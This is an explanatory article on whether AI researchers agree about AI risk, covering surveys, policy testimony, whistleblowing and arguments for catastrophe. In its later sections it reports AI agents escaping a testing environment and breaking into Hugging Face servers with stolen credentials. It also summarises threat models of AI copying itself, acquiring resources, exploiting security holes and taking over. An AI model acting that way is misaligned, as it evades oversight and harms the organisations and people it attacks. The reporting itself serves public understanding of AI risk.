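# AI researchers in policy debates, and whether they agree about AI risk

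## What would count as a consensus among AI researchers

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, the people who publish on AI systems or build them, regularly take part in public debates over how governments should treat the technology. They sign open letters, testify before legislatures, sit on international panels, and campaign for or against bills. Politicians and journalists often present their statements as the view of the field, but reports of what researchers think conflict, so the field may not have a single view.

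In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In a large survey later that year, half of the respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably permanent at 5% or more. Scientific American covered the result with open scepticism in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

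A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answer seems to be no.

Both results can be true, because a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation. The two surveys also went to different people.

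### Who gets called an AI researcher

There is no official list of AI researchers, so anyone surveying them has to compile one. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues started with everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, about 21,800 people. They found email addresses for 20,066 and received 2,778 replies. Researchers whose technical work has passed review at the field's most selective venues are probably the narrowest group that still deserves to be called the field.

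O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the full account of the UCL survey. They identified 165,226 different authors from 43,325 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in four computer-science categories, invited 99,516 of them and analysed 4,260 responses. Their population includes engineers who apply AI tools to other problems and social scientists who study AI's effects. A quarter of the respondents did not describe their job as mostly involving AI.

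Staff at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are a third group. OpenAI alone had roughly 3,000 employees by 2025. Many lab staff publish little, and many are not researchers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 lab employees signed a single statement in July 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) used the name of the whole field for the same signatories in its headline, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, but called them "tech workers" in the article's first line.

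Far fewer people specialize in AI safety, which means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. By one estimate, there were about 1,100 full-time positions in the field worldwide in 2025, about 600 of them technical. The total is under 1% of the number of preprint authors. Researchers on AI's social effects, such as bias, surveillance or job losses, are harder to count because they publish in law, sociology and philosophy as well as computer science, and the UCL count includes only those who post preprints in its four categories.

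Who counts as an expert depends on the question. A person who designs image classifiers has no special knowledge of labour markets or treaty verification. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research but are not known to be unusually skilled at forecasting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead required its experts to have at least two years of work on AI risk or at least three substantive publications. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of others. Nine of its 272 experts reported working at a frontier company. A finding about "experts" from that panel and one from the conference authors Grace and colleagues surveyed may be based on almost entirely different people.

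### What researchers could agree about

A consensus also has to be about something specific. Researchers may agree on facts and probabilities, such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. They may agree on priorities, meaning which harms deserve money and attention first. They may also agree on policies, such as whether a government should license powerful models.

Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. One wants to slow development down, since no airline or power station could operate at such odds. The other wants her own country's labs to speed up, because she expects a less careful rival to build the same systems anyway. They agree about the size of the risk but want opposite laws. Their disagreement may be about values, or about the factual question of what a slowdown would achieve.

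Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues agreed more about safety research than about the pace of AI progress. Seventy per cent thought society should give safety research more priority than it does. But when asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These differences between groups do not show that the same individuals held both opinions, but they do make it unsafe to infer which policy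 researchers favour from what they believe about risk.

### Consensus, majority, median and silence

A consensus is agreement on a stated claim by nearly all of a stated group. It does not require unanimity. The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, imagines 100 people who are each 95% likely to accept a claim. The chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. Requiring unanimity would rule out almost every consensus in the history of science, including the one that HIV causes AIDS, which a few scientists still reject.

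A majority falls well short of a consensus. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, so a headline that most AI researchers expect AGI would be accurate but would leave out the quarter who disagreed. The survey also found something close to a real consensus: fewer than 1% of respondents agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. But near-unanimity is easy to reach on a claim as weak as the one that AI could have a positive impact.

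Medians are more misleading because they look like a shared opinion. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. On one of Grace and colleagues' extinction questions, the median was 5%, the mean was 16%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. A median of 5% could come from a field where nearly everyone says 5%, or from one where many say zero, many say 50% and only a handful fall in between. Grace and colleagues write that the wide spread shows there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such an outcome is certain or implausible. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace, who led it, treats the numbers as rough estimates, useful mainly for refuting the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

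Most of the researchers invited to these surveys are missing from the results. About 15% of those whom Grace and colleagues reached took part, and about 4% of those whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited were included in the analysis. Some people were indifferent or too busy to respond, while others declined because of their views. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the Grace survey and declined because he thought their framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. Safety specialists, by contrast, are probably keener to respond. AI Impacts estimates that they made up roughly 10% of respondents at most, because only about that share reported having thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

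Bostrom and Müller (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reproduce the letter they sent before 2014 to survey the 100 most cited people in the field. In it, they warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". No later survey of the field at large has come close to full participation.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

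Even a real consensus can be wrong. Miller argues that outsiders who cannot check a claim can trust a consensus on it when knowledge is the best explanation for the agreement. The rival explanations are luck, a shared bias, several different biases that favour the same conclusion, and a deliberate decision to present a single position. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but the actual cause was bacteria. An influential paper, accepted ideas about what could live in a stomach, and drug companies' income from antacids all biased them towards this mistake.

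Miller gives three conditions that make such explanations unlikely, each a matter of degree. One is that several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, so that it does not depend on the quirks of a single method. Forecasts about advanced AI meet this condition poorly. Grace and colleagues list available methods, including extending trends, comparing past technologies and probing current systems, but add that there are no established ways of making these judgements well.

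The parties must also share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their words. Grace and colleagues effectively tested this by asking some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The two events are almost the same as described, and nobody has a settled explanation for the gap of nearly 70 years. O’Donovan and colleagues left "AGI" undefined, so the 51% who called it inevitable may have had quite different machines in mind.

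The last condition is social diversity among those who agree. Miller imagines a consensus, backed by studies of many kinds, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. An outsider then learns that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence is as varied as it looked before, but money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. AI research has a similar problem, because the companies that sell AI employ many of the people who know it best. A less obvious problem is that few people who think the risk negligible will become safety specialists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) extends the criticism to the whole research community, which is richer than most of the world and more used to gaining from new technology. In the UCL survey, 81% of respondents were men.

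Following the social theorist Steve Fuller, Miller treats agreement among people polled separately as "accidental", because each person reached the answer alone, for private reasons, and may answer differently if the question is reworded. On this view, a poll can show that AI researchers share an opinion, but we would have to examine their reasons to show that the opinion is knowledge.

### The comparison with climate science

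People who speak of a scientific consensus in politics usually have climate change in mind, where researchers measured consensus by reading papers. A 2004 study reviewed 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 with the keywords "climate change". Three quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that human activity was warming the planet, and none disagreed. The rest dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position.

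A much larger count followed in 2013. Two raters, working independently and without seeing the authors' names, classified each of 11,944 abstracts. About a third endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66% took no position. The well-known 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. To check whether the other papers' authors doubted the claim, the team asked authors to rate their own papers. Among the rated papers whose abstracts took no position, more than half endorsed the claim. Abstracts in that literature mostly left the claim out because it no longer needed arguing.

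Counting papers works badly for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Climate papers report measurements of warming that is already under way, whereas the AI systems that people fear most do not exist yet, so a paper about them can offer an argument, a forecast or an experiment on a weaker model. Readers also can't infer an author's opinion from a paper on faster image recognition that never mentions extinction. The papers that do mention it come largely from people who chose the subject because they take it seriously, so a count would mostly measure who writes about the topic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that prominent AI papers overwhelmingly express values related to technical performance, which may bias the literature in the other direction, toward emphasizing benefits over harms. Counting papers would work better for claims about existing systems, such as whether a given kind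 of model produces biased decisions.

The climate counts also measured agreement on only one factual claim, and the 2004 article said that the question of what to do about climate change was still open.

### Advice and advocacy

Researchers give advice when they tell a government what is known and how certain it is, and they engage in advocacy when they argue in public for a policy or a priority. Both are legitimate, and the same person may do both. Advice depends on the evidence, while advocacy also depends on judgements about which risks are tolerable and who should bear the costs. Researchers have no more authority on those judgements than any other citizen.

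The 2023 extinction statement is advocacy because it says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI *should* be a priority, though it depends on the factual premise that the risk is real. The article by O'Donovan and colleagues both reports findings and advocates. It reports that 3% of respondents put existential risk first, and it urges policymakers to work on harms already of public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A reader can accept the figure and reject the recommendation, because a risk that few people rank first may still be worth guarding against.

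Real agreement is hardest to distinguish from the appearance of agreement when a group issues joint advice. Miller recounts how leading geneticists presented a united front in a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences, while disagreeing sharply about which doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

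## How AI researchers take part in policy

The most formal way for a researcher to address lawmakers is to testify at a hearing. On 25 July 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee asked Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei how Congress should regulate AI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). It was the committee's fifth AI hearing that year. *The Future is Here* (2023), a client briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a mood of "bipartisan unanimity" in favour of regulation.

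In his written statement, included in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell introduced himself as an AI researcher with over 40 years in the field. He had spent the last decade on the problem of control, meaning how people can keep power over machines that become more powerful than they are. He also told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach (2026), who studied six hearings held by the same Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024 in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, notes that he did not explain at the hearing how he reached that figure.

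The senators accepted the promised benefits more readily than the proposed remedies. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter earlier that year asking labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He also listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". In May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told the same subcommittee that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. Leach finds that senators often dropped such qualifications when they repeated what witnesses had said.

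The last hearing in Leach's series, "Insiders' Perspectives", featured people who had left the industry, including Margaret Mitchell, a former Google scientist who works on AI ethics, and William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff. Committees choose witnesses based on what they want to discuss. In March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) reports that its industry witnesses talked about labour shortages, healthcare and robotics, and that the hearing was deliberately steered away from doomsday scenarios.

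### Government posts, campaign bodies and lectures

Some researchers advise ministers or take government jobs. When the British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, Bengio and Paul Christiano both joined its advisory board. At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later became technical director of the US AI Safety Institute, where, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026), he worked on the government's technical ability to evaluate AI. In Britain, Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, the taskforce's successor. Both institutes have tested some companies' models before release, so their staff can see evidence that a professor testifying in the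 Senate cannot. However, they give up much of their freedom to publicly argue for a particular law.

Governments also commission reports from researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came from a group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed an AI safety bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill, was one of the group's three leaders.

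Other researchers have founded organisations. Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research body, in 2025 to develop AI that is safer by design than the autonomous agents the labs are building. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, founded Evitable, which tries to organise the public against the race to build superintelligent AI. Its name is a response to the claim that such AI is inevitable. Leach found that claim to be one of the three most common ideas in the Senate hearings.

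Public lectures let researchers reach people who don't read hearing transcripts. Geoffrey Hinton hosts an annual series in Toronto, and in November 2026 Christiano spoke there on three consecutive evenings about alignment, self-improving AI and governance. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and said of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

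The 10% figure is a forecast, while the call to stop is advocacy. Christiano was hard to categorize, since he had worked for a lab and for the US government, ran a research nonprofit, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The lecture series is unlikely to present a cross-section of the field, because it is meant to bring AI safety researchers before the public and its nominating committee includes Hinton and the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

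### Researchers who oppose regulation or press other concerns

Researchers also take part in policy debates to argue against limits. William Dally, the chief scientist of NVIDIA, which sells the chips on which most large models run, told the Senate subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He argued that anyone could read the published algorithms and easily send the software anywhere in the world. If so, national limits would fail to contain the risks, whether they are large or small. He also asked senators to weigh concerns about security and abuse against the US lead in the technology. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, have opposed strict rules for model developers in articles and on social media.

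A third group wants more regulation, but for harms that are already happening. Joy Buolamwini's research showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She turned her findings into a public campaign that earned her a meeting with President Biden, according to *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (2024). Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until she left the company in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Leach writes that Google ousted her, while Google maintained that she had resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has also sent people into government. Its managing director, Sarah West, was a senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission.

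Much of this work takes place outside Congress. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use technology, have testified in state senates and helped local groups deal with city ordinances on surveillance. *Regulating AI* (2026) finds that researchers in this field who work on AI policy have concentrated on fairness, and reports a criticism that the field tends to mobilise only once harm is evident. *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool, designed around an existing Washington State policy, that helps labour organisers estimate the wages a worker lost when a platform's algorithm shut off the worker's account, and contest the decision. A journalist trying to find out what AI researchers want would probably miss this project, because the researchers built software for a union instead of writing to a newspaper.

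### How many researchers take part

No published survey of the field appears to show how many AI researchers have ever dealt with a policymaker. O'Donovan and colleagues write that "a few powerful voices" dominate the public debate and that we hear relatively little from the scientists doing the work, but they give this as the reason for their survey, not as a finding.

Leach gives the most useful count of witnesses, but it is confusing. She writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants" in the six hearings, but her list has 21 names. She lists eight of them only under the technology industry, four with both a present or former industry tie and another role, and one, Saunders, only as formerly in the industry. Industry's share was therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on how one counts people such as Bengio, whom she lists under both academia and industry. Even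 the higher figure doesn't support her description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry.

Even a clear split between industry and academia would not show how many researchers take part. Among the industry witnesses, Dally runs a research organisation, while Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, is a lawyer. Leach classes seven witnesses wholly or partly as academics, but only Bengio, Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus work on AI. The others include a law professor and a journalism professor. Going by their careers, about seven of the 21 witnesses had done technical work on AI, or ten if we include the heads of three companies that make or detect synthetic media.

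Witness lists also depend on who was invited, so they cannot show how many other researchers would have come if asked. They leave out private contact, which may matter more. West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, attributed the friendliness of Altman's first Senate hearing partly to a private dinner he had given for lawmakers. She also accused executives of encouraging the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand, because this leaves the industry to explain it.

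Surveys of scientists in general are a poor substitute for data on how AI researchers take part in policy. In an older Pew Research Center poll, reported by E&E News, 87% of 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science agreed that scientists should get involved in public policy debates, and 51% said they communicated with journalists. Neither figure measures how many scientists advise policymakers. A survey of more than 5,000 faculty members at 30 US universities, described in Grow's *Stimulus for sharing science*, did cover meeting policymakers, but it measured willingness and grouped such meetings with press interviews, opinion articles and public meetings.

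In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) writes that most AI researchers have never worked on building a scientific consensus for policy. This is one insider's judgement, but the available figures are consistent with it. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, had more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, while 96 experts contributed to the main international report on AI safety.

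The same few researchers participate through several channels. Bengio has testified, advised the British government, led the international report and founded LawZero. Christiano has been an adviser, an official, a lecturer and a member of a board connected to a lab. Adding up the people in each channel would therefore count some of them several times. Publicly known participants are probably a very small share of the field, even if many more researchers have quietly answered an official's questions or commented on a draft rule.

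### What draws researchers in, and what holds them back

AI researchers who take part in policy debates usually cite duty. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), written by scientists from Google, Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere, says they felt "a sense of civic responsibility" to communicate with the public. They volunteered their time over nine months. They also had unusual access, and the experts they thank include Barack Obama and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Early-career researchers could rarely spare the time and would not have the same contacts.

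Universities offer researchers little reward for policy work. In *Researcher engagement in policy deemed societally beneficial yet unrewarded*, Singh, Farjalla and colleagues (2020) surveyed 634 established researchers and 458 students from many countries, and found that they considered policy work good for society but unrewarded. Promotion committees may not regard public work outside journals and conferences as legitimate, according to *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis*. Laws and policy documents also do not usually cite academic papers or credit individual researchers, according to *The Future of HCI-Policy Collaboration* (2024), so a researcher whose work shaped a rule may have no record of that influence to put on a CV.

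Officials cannot read thousands of AI papers, so they need someone to summarize the evidence. Bommasani observes that AI researchers give such summaries less prestige than new results, and that the NeurIPS call for papers does not mention them.

*Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* (2025) suggests that helping to write guidelines could also benefit researchers' careers by bringing them new collaborators and more influence. It notes that most earlier evidence on the question comes from researchers' own impressions, so the complaints about missing rewards also rest largely on perception.

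Many academics do not know how to begin taking part in policy. *The Future of Research on Social Technologies* (2024) reports that participants at a workshop on social technologies saw policy as part of their work but were unsure how far to engage and how to turn results into recommendations. Participants from the policy world told them to concentrate on a clear message and leave out the details. That is sensible advice for getting a legislator's attention, but those details often include the researcher's uncertainty. Altman's caveat about curing cancer had disappeared by the subcommittee's next hearing, and a researcher who omits such caveats from the start will sound more certain than the evidence allows.

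Policy work carries the most career risk for researchers without a permanent post. A professor with tenure and a Turing Award can spend a year on it at little risk, while a doctoral student who does so may not find a job. The best-known participants are therefore likely to be older and more secure than the field as a whole. This does not imply that they are more or less worried about AI than their colleagues, since researchers who think the dangers are exaggerated face the same career risks when they take part in policy.

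### Speaking out from inside a lab

Employees of the frontier labs have further reasons for caution. Many have signed confidentiality agreements, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains how these can make staff censor themselves even when their employer has invited outside reviewers to question them. Groups also tend to be less honest when all their members share in a reward, such as a rise in the company's value. The company also faces a legal risk, because a record that it knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company.

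Few employees can give up a job so easily, and the law does not protect them well if they stay. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that US whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the large models. It adds that a company may break no law when it does something plainly risky, such as releasing a model without following its own safety policy. An employee who reported this might have no legal violation to point to. California later protected some lab employees in a 2025 law, mainly those whose job is to manage the most serious risks.

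The best-known protest against these conditions is the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future superintelligent systems, had just resigned, which added to concern about the company's safety practices, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Until shortly before the letter, OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. It also asked that current and former employees remain free to take their concerns to the public until such a process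 existed. Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, describe the letter as a call for more transparency and a culture of criticism.

The letter had 13 signatories, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to give his name. Bengio, Hinton and Russell, none of whom worked for a lab by then, endorsed the letter. This pattern is fairly good evidence that employees feared consequences, though 13 people are too few to show how common the fear was. The letter is weak evidence about what lab staff expect from AI, because its list of risks ranges from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction, and a person could sign it while caring about only one of them.

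Researchers have since made more detailed proposals for protecting whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends that governments ban retaliation, as US law already does for people who report financial wrongdoing, and pay rewards to some whistleblowers. It warns against making the rewards too generous at first, because companies might cite them as a reason to resist safety audits.

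In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early coverage, such as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation. The Associated Press then reported both sides' accounts on 9 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which ABC News also carried.

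The background was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without giving further details, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

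OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the three had shared. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer. Outsiders would need to see the material to judge how serious the breach was. Google gave a similar reason for dismissing Margaret Mitchell in 2021, saying that she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

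The three researchers also wrote in their letter that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, might have discouraged open disagreement about safety there. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. The remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs after an investigation into sensitive information. Unless the company tells them exactly what they were not allowed to share, the safest course for each of them is to tell outside evaluators less.

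## The case that leading researchers agree AI could be catastrophic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, publicly warned that AI could end humanity. Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's top scientists working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed him, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that a 10% risk "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

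Those who see a consensus of concern behind such statements rely on five claims:

1. The most cited AI researchers hold that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The wider field gives extinction a probability too high to ignore.
3. People at rival companies and in rival countries share the concern.
4. Several of them changed their minds, against their own interest.
5. Even a small chance of extinction is enough to make the risk a priority.

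Surveys, papers and biographies can test the claims about what experts believe and whether they are sincere. The claim that a small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify action is about what society should do, so no survey can settle it. It also makes the other claims much less important, because anyone who accepts it needs experts to agree only that the danger is real, not that it is likely.

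### What the best-known researchers have signed

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the most cited scientists in any field, and both say that AI could lead to human extinction. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which they wrote with 23 co-authors, sets out their reasons. They circulated the paper in autumn 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024. It starts from the fact that companies are building AI systems that pursue goals on their own. The reward signal used in training usually fails to capture everything the designers want, so a system may learn to pursue something else. It could then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and exploit security holes in code it had written. People might also hand over control, because a company that paid staff to check every AI decision would lose business to one that didn't. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023)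 write that, at worst, the result could be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper gave no probability of catastrophe.

The abstract calls the article a "short consensus paper", but also says that researchers lack a consensus about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The consensus was therefore among the 25 people who signed, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with them and considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).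 It is therefore accurate to say that many of the most cited researchers agree AI could be catastrophic, but not that all of them do.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines how people might lose control if AI took over AI research and development (R&D). Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic also signed.

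AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. If they could do all the research too, each advance would produce more and better automated researchers, which would reach the next advance sooner. An intelligence explosion would occur if this loop sped up so much that years of progress took months or less.

Whether that happens depends largely on the returns to research effort, called *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Ideas get harder to find over time, which lowers *r*. Even after full automation, progress fades if *r* is below 1, but it keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

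Computing power is the bottleneck that could most easily invalidate this calculation. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. It is unclear whether experiments need this, according to the paper.

They describe three dangers. AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, or a government or company could use it to escape the usual checks on power. In the last case, people would cause the catastrophe using AI that worked as they intended, so two signatories may be worried about quite different events. They ask governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to pace it, and prepare for the effects. Like the Science authors, they give no probability of catastrophe and stress how much is uncertain. Seven people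 signed both papers, so the newer one adds less independent support than its list of names suggests.

### The wider field, rival companies and other countries

The usual evidence for the field as a whole is the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median answer to one question about the probability of human extinction was 5%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) cites the survey for the cautious claim that many AI researchers think a loss of control could lead to human extinction. The paper says only that opinions vary on how probable this is.

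Leaders at competing AI companies share this concern. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that the future goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the risk of extinction was "not zero" and that "anything beyond that is just me guessing", but that it would be irresponsible not to talk about it. Because the concern comes from competitors, it is hard to explain as one company's publicity stunt.

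These warnings could still be industry publicity. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Every frontier lab gains if investors believe its product may soon be the most powerful technology in history. Warnings from people with no such product to sell are better evidence. Hinton left Google, and Bengio runs a nonprofit, though a nonprofit for safer AI also needs donors who take the danger seriously.

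The evidence from other countries is thinner. Four of the 25 Science authors worked at Chinese universities, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, another Turing Award winner. None of the 2026 paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. Four academics are enough to show that the worry is not purely Western, but too few to show much about what most Chinese researchers think.

### Changes of mind

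Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he and his peers had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He thinks the main difficulty is that a system can be intelligent without wanting what people want.

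Bengio has said that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made him rethink how soon machines might match people, and he turned his research towards safety. By 2023 he was warning that loss of control could come in "as little as a few years", as quoted in *Taking control* (2023), which argues for strict international limits. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) reports that he recently wrote an open letter asking workers at the frontier labs to consider leaving.

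Paul Christiano's views changed in a different way. He had worried about AI safety for a decade, but according to Semafor, he had long believed that the technology would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now thinks neither can be relied on.

People rarely disown their life's work for advantage, so these reversals are good evidence of sincerity. They are weaker evidence that the new belief is correct, and the sacrifice is not always as large as it looks. Hinton was 75 and had already won his field's top honours when he left Google. Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, as fellow medallist Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. There is also a selection effect,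 because the press reports on famous researchers who become alarmed but not on those who quietly become less worried.

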